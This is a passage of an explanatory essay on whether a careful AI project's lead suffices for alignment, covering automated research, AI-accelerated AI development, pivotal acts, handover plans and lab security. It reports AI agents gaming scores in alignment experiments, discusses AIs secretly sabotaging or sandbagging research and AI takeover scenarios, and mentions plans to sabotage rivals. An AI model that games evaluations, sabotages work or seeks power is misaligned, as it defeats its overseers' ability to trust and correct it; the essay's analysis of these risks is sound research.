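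### How many researchers can a problem use?

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds this kind of limit to a model of economic growth. Economists usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible for very large numbers of researchers. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one team would. And no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests.

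He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and put the results together. A good simulator is an example, because it lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. In his model:

**effective research = the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that people or AIs can use in parallel**

Once AI does the research, the available effort could grow extremely fast. Trammell describes three cases:

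- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, progress takes off as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still takes off, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

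Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

Trammell expects two bottlenecks in AI research. One is that some steps in an experiment have to happen one after another. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening a single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. The other is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from each other's results. AI researchers have an advantage here, because a new copy can start with everything an existing one knows. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

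These limits would also slow a rival's capabilities research, so they put the careful project at a disadvantage only if a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research has to be done in sequence.

AI researchers can become more skilled as well as more numerous. Trammell points out that they could develop good "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments, much faster than people do. If a better researcher needs four rounds of experiments where others need eight, the part of the research that must be done in sequence takes half as long.

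### Can AI shorten the serial steps?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of this ability. They gave AI models eight machine-learning problems, which included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code. The experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, for at most 40 hours of chip time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions. They compared each model with the best human attempt:

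**compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs for a result / chip hours the model needs for it**

Because the experiments run one after another, a multiplier of 2 means the same result takes half the chip time. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the 12 serial months in the earlier example were all experiments of this kind, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut them to 5.2 months and the whole project to 7.

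Much of alignment research lacks the quick numerical score that came with every TasteVal problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Newer models have also improved mostly by matching the experts faster. Their lead in the quality of final results has grown steadily but more slowly, without the recent acceleration.

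None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts and the better models combined known methods, so the test can't show whether experts or models would be quicker to invent a new one.

Mathematics offers stronger evidence that AI can shorten serial work. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote that the proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof and that human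 experts have understood it.

This was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

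Each step of a proof depends on earlier ones, so it is hard to believe that serial thinking must take AI as long as it takes people. Soares drew his examples of slow conceptual work largely from mathematics, and the fixed 25-year pieces of work in his toy model now look much less plausible for questions that can be stated precisely.

His main concern, however, was finding the right concepts. People had already stated the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture when the AI began working on it, and Lean could reject a wrong proof at once. Under those conditions, an AI can try thousands of bad ideas without misleading anyone. Alignment has no such checker, and nobody has stated a theorem whose proof would show that an AGI will do what its developers intend. Even with a proof about a simplified model, people would still have to judge whether the model fits the real system.

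### Experiments on alignment itself

Anthropic researchers have tested automated alignment research on problems where they could measure success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong AI model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles people supervising an AI more intelligent than they are. They scored each method from 0 (the strong model did no better than its teacher) to 1 (it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers).

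Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel and reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents shared their findings and code, but each started with a different research direction. When the researchers left out these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress, much as Trammell's remark about a hundred Einsteins would suggest.

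The success did not carry over well to a larger system. The researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup, and it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw enough information from the model, so the method may still work.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a programming task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. A human team could find these tricks because it knew what a fair solution looked like.

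In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took more precautions against cheating. They had agents develop training methods against ten common failures, including deception and flattery. A second AI inspected the code for shortcuts, and the agents never saw the test examples. For all ten failures, the leading method also worked on a test whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large.

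The researchers also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

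These experiments show that AI can already do some alignment research in hours or days. But Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. MIRI's case for a long delay depends mostly on such problems.

### Who checks the researchers?

Carlsmith describes several ways the plan could fail. An AI capable of excellent alignment research might secretly be seeking power, and sabotage the research or deliberately do mediocre work. An AI without that aim might still do poorly because alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from, or because its developers had not done the tedious work of adapting it to the job. The developers might also be unable to tell good research from bad. Even if they got an alignment MVP, they could give it too little time or computing power,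 or the problem could be too hard for any amount of expert-level research.

He thinks research is fairly easy to judge when the aim is to raise a score. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is the hardest, because often people can only think about it and argue. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is any good.

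Safety researchers can disagree about which proposals are better even when the proposals are for experiments. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of such proposals and tried to choose pairs where human researchers agreed about which was better. It estimates that other researchers would still agree with the chosen answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI trained on such judgments would learn from answers that are wrong or disputed in nearly a quarter of cases.

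Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work. Automated researchers could, for example, run many tests of whether one AI can reliably find the flaws in another's argument.

The plan can seem circular, since a developer needs trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Carlsmith answers that an AI doing this research only has to match top human experts, so it can be much weaker than the superintelligence it helps to align. People can also keep checking its work. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have.

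This answer works well for experiments that people can repeat. It is weaker for conceptual research, where people partly rely on knowing that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, given the agents that cheated for a better score. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity might help. Anthropic's interpretability team now favors safety work that could be useful within 18 months, but a project with a 12-month lead might need these tools sooner.

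Checking the research also takes time. If AI finishes the research in 3 months and people need 4 more to decide whether to trust it, the delay is 7 months. The project could let AI do the checking as well, but then it would have to trust the AI systems that did the checking.

### The same labor builds stronger AI

AI that can do alignment research can also help build the next, more capable AI. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was helping Anthropic do this (summarized in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed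 the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much more labor it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Better AI comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, she estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square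 root of labor. Doubling overall progress would therefore take four to nine times as much labor, and perhaps ten times once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten assistants. If she is right, AI is already speeding up some serial work. But the same arithmetic suggests a smaller gain for alignment than the first row of the table shows. If alignment research also depends equally on labor and experiments, ten times the labor makes it only about 3.2 times as fast, so 30 months of work would take 9.5 months instead of 3. A project could reduce this problem by moving chips from capabilities research to safety research.

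Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress had doubled without hitting a shortage of computing power. He takes this as evidence against the strictest claims about a computing bottleneck, though he thinks one could still appear later.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. But in an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

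OpenAI's data seem at first to show a far larger acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

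That does not mean that AI made OpenAI's research seven times as fast. The LessWrong user gw offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power at once. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what makes them useful. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of AI capability show no such break in the trend.

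METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence that AI speeds up AI development, because the investigators saw internal data and tried to separate the causes. A doubling is enough to change the race. A rival that was 12 months behind at the old pace would arrive in 6 if its own research also became twice as fast. Leaving aside the time the careful project needs to use its AGI, it can finish first only if:

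**speed-up of its safety work / speed-up of the rival's capabilities work ≥ safety delay / lead**

With 30 months of safety work and a 12-month lead, AI has to speed up safety research at least 2.5 times as much as it speeds up the rival. If the rival becomes twice as fast, the lead shrinks to 6 months. Ten times the labor is then enough if all the safety work is divisible, because the work would take 3 months. It is not enough if 12 months of the work are serial and stay at human speed, and even the 7-month estimate based on TasteVal would be a month too long.

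## How long a lead would be enough, and what would it be used for?

A careful project's lead has to cover both the extra time it spends on safety and the time it needs to use its AGI to stop later rivals. Estimates of the lead required range from a few months to more than ten years, largely because people want to use the time for different things.

### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI's 2017 strategy, which reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted to something people could do now, had eight steps:

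1. In the long run, humanity works out what future would be best for all sentient beings, and creates it.
2. To do this without locking in a mistake, people need a stable period in which to improve their judgment and learn to align fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before that, somebody has to end the acute risk period, in which one careless AGI project could destroy the world.
4. Ending it takes a new technology.
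5. The likeliest way to get that technology in time is an AGI that carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. This AGI should be aligned and have only the abilities it needs.
7. The project that builds it needs a technological edge and a detailed understanding of how its system works.
8. Leading researchers therefore have to steer early toward designs that people can understand and align.

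The lead only has to last until the acute risk is over. After that nobody is racing, and people can take their time over the harder questions.

Bensinger, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*, distinguished two degrees of alignment. "Strawberry alignment", named after the example of putting a strawberry on a plate, is enough for an AGI to carry out one limited task safely. Aligning an AGI with humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, is much harder. Bensinger thought strawberry alignment might be achievable within a year or two of people learning how to build AGI. If people knew how to achieve it, he would give humanity at least a 10% chance of surviving and flourishing.

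MIRI called this its main scenario but thought less likely paths also deserved some effort. A reader of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* asked which technologies other than AGI could end the acute risk, and guessed human intelligence enhancement and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any alternative.

### The pivotal act

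Yudkowsky calls the step that ends the acute risk the "pivotal act". He discussed it online in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was about alignment.

Yudkowsky said that once developers can build AGI and scale it to dangerous levels, only very few actors will have it for the first "3 months or 2 years". After that, he said, too many people will have code that destroys the world if someone turns up its intelligence. He described this as the best case, in which people had already solved many of the social problems.

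His usual example of a pivotal act is to build microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air, and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He uses the example to show how powerful the act has to be, and does not propose doing it. Such machines would have to cope with the complications of the outside world, so aligning an AGI to build them would take an enormous amount of work. He had another act in mind that would take less alignment work but be just as unacceptable politically, and he did not say what it was. Nobody else can estimate how long that act would take, so part of the required lead is unknown.

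In a group discussion the same month, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind building AGI first and another developer following a year later. If that developer was Anthropic, it might also refrain from making its system dangerously powerful. Within two years, though, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from each other. Even if the first three groups held back, he expected the fourth to go ahead.

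The safe project therefore needs a lead over the first rival that will not hold back, which may not be its nearest rival. If each group that gets AGI has an 80% chance of restraint, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold back is 41% with four groups and 11% with ten. Restraint can provide extra time while few groups have AGI, but not much once AGI spreads.

Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which the AGI would make faster progress on alignment than people can. He thought an AI that mainly learned to understand the world and answer questions might become much more intelligent than people without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky answered that this would need a better-aligned system than his own plan would, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both tasks more dangerous than engineering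 tiny machines. Calling the work "intellectual" would not make it safe, since anything a powerful AI writes can affect the world once people act on it.

Yudkowsky said he would be extremely interested if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures without any catastrophe, as Ngo thought possible, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would end the danger. The automated alignment research of 2026 is closer to Ngo's proposal, though so far it has mostly dealt with problems where people can measure success.

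### What MIRI's figures assume

In the 2017 document, Yudkowsky set one year as the minimum lead and two years as adequate. The lead was to come from computing power, talent and private insights, and competitors should have trouble catching up even when they tried. DeepMind was his obvious candidate, though it would have had to improve in other ways. If it did, he guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth".

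He also described an ideal world in which a single global project had far more computing power and researchers than anyone else, and something stopped other projects from racing it. The project could choose transparency over capability every time and take ten or more extra years to ensure alignment. He called this unrealistic and advised against attempting it, because he expected the wrong people to end up in command.

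His most likely scenario included at least one year in which the project has an AGI but cannot yet align it well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone who had the system could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. A one-year lead would run out before the pivotal act began, and a two-year lead would leave at most 12 months for it.

Yudkowsky's February 2017 estimate leaves even less time. He estimated that if a reckless team would need four years or more to build AGI, safety would add at least two years, which would use up an entire "adequate" lead. The two estimates are compatible only for shorter projects. If a reckless team would need two years, safety would add at least one year, and a two-year lead would leave at most one year for the pivotal act. Two years therefore seems to be the shortest lead that gave him some hope, and he did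 not say it would be enough.

By 2021 he thought that even a handful of cooperating projects could not align a sufficiently powerful AGI in the two years they would have before the world ended. He said they would need a "miracle", meaning a technical surprise that made alignment easier than he expected, and would still need time to use it.

### Later plans for using a lead

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, imagined a cautious company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI soon and is somewhat ahead of its competitors. Magma may cause a catastrophe if it uses its AI too early, but if it waits too long, a less careful company may cause one. Magma can use its lead to test its systems and then have them help with alignment research, defence and the detection of dangerous projects elsewhere. In this scenario, no single act has to end the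 danger.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, 2025) tells the story of an AI race with two endings. In the first, the race continues and AI takes over. The second, written afterward from roughly the same premises, is more hopeful. The leading company starts 3–9 months ahead of the other companies, and China is later only a few months behind. In the hopeful ending, the leader gets extra computing power from other American companies, returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and builds safer systems from there. The story describes one way a lead of a few months might be enough, but it isn't evidence that it would be.

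In July 2026, the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published its recommended plan, *AI 2040*. In this plan, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The alternatives include Plan B, in which the United States sabotages China's AI program and uses the resulting lead to work on safety, and Plan C, which Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?* labels "Burn the Lead". The letters follow a scheme that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced in 2025 to sort plans by how much political support for safety they need.

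Plan C is the closest to MIRI's argument. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains how Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen would carry it out. They assume a responsible company leads by 1–12 months and is willing to slow down for several of them. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI development and safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. Finally, it hands control to the AI, which builds its own successors and makes the strategic decisions.

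The company pauses late because better AI gets more safety research done per month. If it has a 6-month lead and keeps one month in reserve for the AI to use after the handover, it can pause for five months. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, that pause equals 50 months of human work. An earlier pause of the same length, when AI makes research only three times as fast, would equal 15. But any step that AI cannot speed up still gets only five months. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect people's understanding to become the bottleneck, since the company would have to hold back a more intelligent AI until its staff had understood and checked the work.

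The AI still has to deal with the company's rivals after the handover. There are four ways it might succeed:

- If alignment is cheap, the project can share its method, and competitors will use it.
- If its own safety precautions do not slow it too much, it can stay ahead of everyone.
- It can get governments to bar competitors from building dangerous AI, or to make them use the expensive alignment method.
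- It can sabotage them.

Sabotage is closest to what Yudkowsky has in mind. Sharing the method needs no pivotal act, but it depends on the low-tax thesis.

A company can also use part of its lead to gain more time. Its AI could develop ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers that persuade governments to slow everyone down. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company letting a rival overtake it, so that it can put all its resources into safety and give the results to whoever finishes first. They doubt a chief executive would allow this.

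| Estimate | Lead or delay | Intended use | Stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 2017 | At least 1 year | Align a minimal AGI and carry out a pivotal act | No figure |
| Adequate project, 2017 | 2 years | The same | No figure, but it "might" work if the project meets every other condition |
| Ideal world, 2017 | 10 years or more | Choose the safer design every time | No figure, because Yudkowsky thought nobody could create such a project |
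| Few actors have AGI, 2021 | 3 months to 2 years | Carry out a pivotal act | No figure, but Yudkowsky expected failure |
| Hopeful ending, 2025 | A few months | Rebuild from a weaker, more transparent model | No figure |
| Plan C, 2026 | 1–12 months | Make AI trustworthy and hand over to it | AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" |
| Plan A, 2026 | 10 years, by agreement | Let alignment research get ahead | Kokotajlo thinks alignment is "probably solvable with enough time" |

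Greenblatt and Larsen are much more willing than Yudkowsky to rely on AI for the research, but they too are pessimistic about a lead of less than a year. They recommend Plan C only for a company that cannot get more time, and they expect companies will actually do something less reasonable.

Under Plan A, rivals would share the delay, so no developer would need a ten-year lead. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports Kokotajlo's view that alignment is probably solvable, but not in the time the current path allows.

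Some readers of *AI 2040* wanted even longer. One preferred to restrict the supply of computing power, which he thought could provide 15–30 years in many scenarios. Another asked what people would do with the time, and suggested making humanity more intelligent first. One of the plan's authors replied that making everyone much more intelligent would almost certainly take more than 30 years. Whole brain emulation might be quicker. The roadmap for Plan C gives a very low-confidence guess of 3–5 years, given powerful AI and an enormous budget, but that is still at least three times the longest lead the plan assumes.

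### What faster progress does to a lead

A lead of six months can mean a small difference in capability or a huge one, depending on how fast AI is improving. If capability, on some measure, doubles at a steady rate, then:

**gap in capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)**

| Capability doubles every | Gap from a 6-month lead | Time a rival needs to close a 1.4-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
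| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1 month |

A project whose AI is eight times as capable as its rival's may find it much easier to defend itself, persuade governments or carry out a pivotal act, but this advantage doesn't give it more time to align that AI. If each round of testing and repair takes three months, a six-month lead allows two rounds, however fast AI is progressing. The same lead may even help safety less when progress is fast, because the project's own system changes more between rounds.

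A lead can run out sooner than expected when progress accelerates. Suppose a project is six months ahead while capability doubles every year, so its system is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the project pauses for safety work and the rival's AI starts to double in capability every two months, the rival catches up in one month instead of six. A project that plans its pause from last year's lead could badly overestimate how long it has.

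Larsen's decade could therefore matter more to alignment than a larger gap between first and second place, because it fits 40 three-month rounds instead of the four that fit in a year.

### Should one project have that much power?

The commenter Mitchell Porter told Bensinger that MIRI's plan was to build an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone. He argued that whoever controlled it would become a kind of world government before anyone had worked out how to govern with such power. They would be tempted to use it for much more than stopping dangerous AI. Porter also doubted that destroying GPUs would work forever, since people can compute in other ways.

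Bensinger agreed that the plan carried serious risks, but he thought the alternative was that everyone dies. He disagreed that the plan resembled conquest, arguing that conquerors fight over scarce resources and that a universe with superintelligence would have more than enough for everyone. He added that the operators would try not to give their own values more weight than other people's, and could debate with the rest of the world before going further.

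This defence assumes that the operators are the kind of people he describes. Yudkowsky had seen the danger in 2017. He expected the first AGI to be too weak to defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to watch every other AGI project closely and would have a veto over anything done with AGI. If they used that veto badly, humanity could lose its whole future. He thought a universe in which 99.9% of sentient beings have no rights could well be worse than extinction. He therefore wanted the project to have trustworthy leaders as well as a long lead. If its leaders were untrustworthy, a longer lead would only make their veto more secure.

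Porter preferred to finish and publish the theory of CEV before AGI arrives, so that whoever builds the first AGI knows what to do with it. He hoped AI would help complete it quickly. Bensinger thought AGI might be only 8 or 25 years away, too soon for a theory that could need decades of experience with working AGIs. An AGI that went straight to CEV would also take control of the future, leaving people less time to notice a mistake. Yudkowsky considered CEV far too difficult for a first attempt.

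Others hope that many developers can defend the world together, without any single group needing a veto. A key hope in Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* is a world where "aligned AIs heavily outnumber misaligned AIs". The aligned AIs could find security flaws before attackers do and help people monitor dangerous projects. Karnofsky accepts that AI might quickly become too powerful for its supervisors, but has seen no reason to think this is more likely than not.

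Yudkowsky replies that no number of limited, aligned AGIs can stop an unrestricted superintelligence once one exists. If he is right, shared defences must prevent anyone from building one, which again requires close control over every project. If attackers have a smaller advantage than he thinks, aligned AIs could contain a dangerous system after it appears, and a careful developer would need a lead only long enough to align its own AI and help others do the same.

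MIRI researchers have since looked for a way to stop the race without relying on the winner. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures and preferred "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and then use them. That plan still gives someone the power to stop everyone else, but the power goes to governments acting together, before anyone has an AGI that could enforce the halt.

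## What secrecy and security would protect a lead?

A careful project can lose its lead overnight if a rival obtains its ideas or a copy of its system. Yudkowsky therefore wrote in a 2017 document that a good AGI project would need much more than a head start.

### Six requirements

Yudkowsky wanted a project to have:

- **Trustworthy command.** The people with legal and practical control of the AGI, including the board, understand how hard and dangerous alignment is.
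- **Closure.** The project can keep its code and ideas within a trusted group.
- **Operational security.** Outsiders, including intelligence agencies, cannot steal the code or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- **Commitment to the common good.** Leaders and staff credibly intend to benefit everyone, and put avoiding harm ahead of plans that merely seem good to them.
- **Alignment mindset.** Somebody who can invent new safety measures has technical control, and everyone else expects alignment to be extremely hard.
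- **Resources.** The project has enough computing power, talent and private insight to stay well ahead of less cautious rivals.

He graded each requirement from "token" upwards. His grades for closure and operational security show how far he thought secrecy had to go:

| Grade | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Researchers may keep a discovery to themselves, at some personal cost | Strangers cannot wander through the building |
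| Improving | Leaders approve a closed group whose members understand why secrecy matters | Encryption and confidentiality agreements keep out casual thieves |
| Adequate | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass government-style screening, and the code stays on guarded computers with no outside connection |
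| Excellent | No entry | Military-grade protection |

Yudkowsky did not recommend military-grade protection, because only a very powerful body could supply it and he doubted that the project could trust such a body. He also warned that when two projects merge, the result is only as secure as the less secure one. A careful company that buys a rival to extend its lead may bring in unscreened people.

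### Security mindset

Yudkowsky considered the alignment mindset the hardest requirement to meet because it depends on the security mindset, which few people have. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled opening an ant farm kit with a friend and finding a card for ordering the ants by mail. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants that way, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down.

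MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) distinguishes a security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", the practice of imagining attacks and blocking each one. Someone with a security mindset looks for the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and tries to do without them.

An ordinarily paranoid programmer might protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else on the computer. That still assumes that no attacker will find both. A better design stores only a scrambled version of each password. The computer can check what a user types against the scrambled version but can't turn it back into the password, so someone who steals the file still can't log in with it.

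Hiding more keys would help less than it seems, because a single flaw could expose the whole disk and every key with it. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each of seven keys, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance of the attacker finding such a flaw, the total risk would be at least 1%, however many keys there were.

The dialogue applies the same reasoning to AGI. Yudkowsky once discussed how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight, and the other person thought it unlikely that an AI would improve that fast. Yudkowsky replied that developers should not have to guess. They can build the system to pause after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it. If the pause works, the system is safe whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

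Ordinary testing is poor at finding rare flaws. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10^2,400 forms. Even if 10^100 of them made a program misbehave, random inputs would practically never include one, but an intelligent attacker could search for one. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that a powerful AI would expose flaws in its own design in a similar way, because it would search very hard for ways to achieve whatever goal its developers had actually given it.

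### Why an adviser is not enough

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the investor Amber suggests that Mr. Topaz's drone company could make up for its leaders' lack of this skill by hiring somebody who has it. The security expert Coral says this would fail, because an outside adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient precaution, and Topaz would bargain each one down. Coral would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a co-founder.

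Topaz might also choose the wrong adviser. Coral cites the investor Paul Graham's "Design Paradox", which is that managers without good taste in design can't tell which designers have it. In the same way, someone without a security mindset may hire a person who only talks impressively about risk.

Amber thinks even a small improvement in the company's chances would be worth having. Coral answers that the chance of success often follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S and almost flat at the bottom. Good advice multiplies the odds of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds against a project are *n* to 1, then:

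**chance of success = 1 / (*n* + 1)**

Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but his chance of success would still be close to zero. The same fivefold improvement is worth far more to a project that starts higher on the curve:

| Odds against | Chance of success | Odds after a fivefold improvement | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
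| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 200,000 to 1 | 0.0005% |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 5.7 to 1 | 15% | 1.1 to 1 | 47% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.2 to 1 | 83% |

On this view, a longer lead does little to help a project whose leaders do not understand the danger. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought OpenAI and DeepMind were both still at the lowest level of alignment mindset.

However, the conclusion depends on Coral's odds, which are a guess about a fictional company. If a real AI company starts at 10 to 1 against, the same advice would raise its chance of success from 9% to 33%, making the adviser extremely valuable.

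Companies may also be able to learn the skill. One reader of the dialogue described a medical equipment maker that put a trusted developer in charge of security and sent him to courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. Another reader, who had worked in fraud prevention, noted that banks tolerate some fraud because stopping all of it would cost more than they lose. That is sensible for a bank, which can repay its customers, but the reasoning does not apply to a failure that nobody survives.

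### What a leak would cost

Yudkowsky thought that if the key ideas leaked from a project on course to build an aligned AGI, someone else could build an unaligned one in less time and with 10% as much labor. He gave no calculation for the 10%, which covers only labor and not the chips the rival would also need.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for comparing gains from better algorithms with gains from more computing power. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends multiply effective computing power by about 15 each year.

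Suppose a rival is a year behind in both ideas and chips, so that it has a fifteenth of the leader's effective computing power. If it steals all the leader's ideas, it is behind only by the factor of five that comes from chips. At the usual pace of progress:

**remaining lead = 12 months × log(5) / log(15) ≈ 7 months**

The leak would shorten the leader's 12-month lead by about 5 months. If the two projects have equal computing power, as MIRI assumes in its argument, the lead consists entirely of ideas and the leader could lose nearly all of it. The rival would still need time and good engineers to use the ideas.

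A rival that steals a model's weights can run the finished system at once, which ends the original developer's lead at that level of capability. The theft could also be catastrophic, because the rival might run the system before anyone had aligned it.

### How leads leak

Developers give away many ideas by publishing them. Yudkowsky complained that whenever researchers want to keep a discovery secret, somebody says that another group will publish something similar six months later. If that is true, secrecy protects at most six months of lead on that idea, but that is still half of a one-year lead.

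Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. A reader of Yudkowsky's document noted that even a project with excellent security could lose ideas this way, since people can quit to join a competitor or start their own company. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from handing over documents, but it is hard to stop them from using what they have learned.

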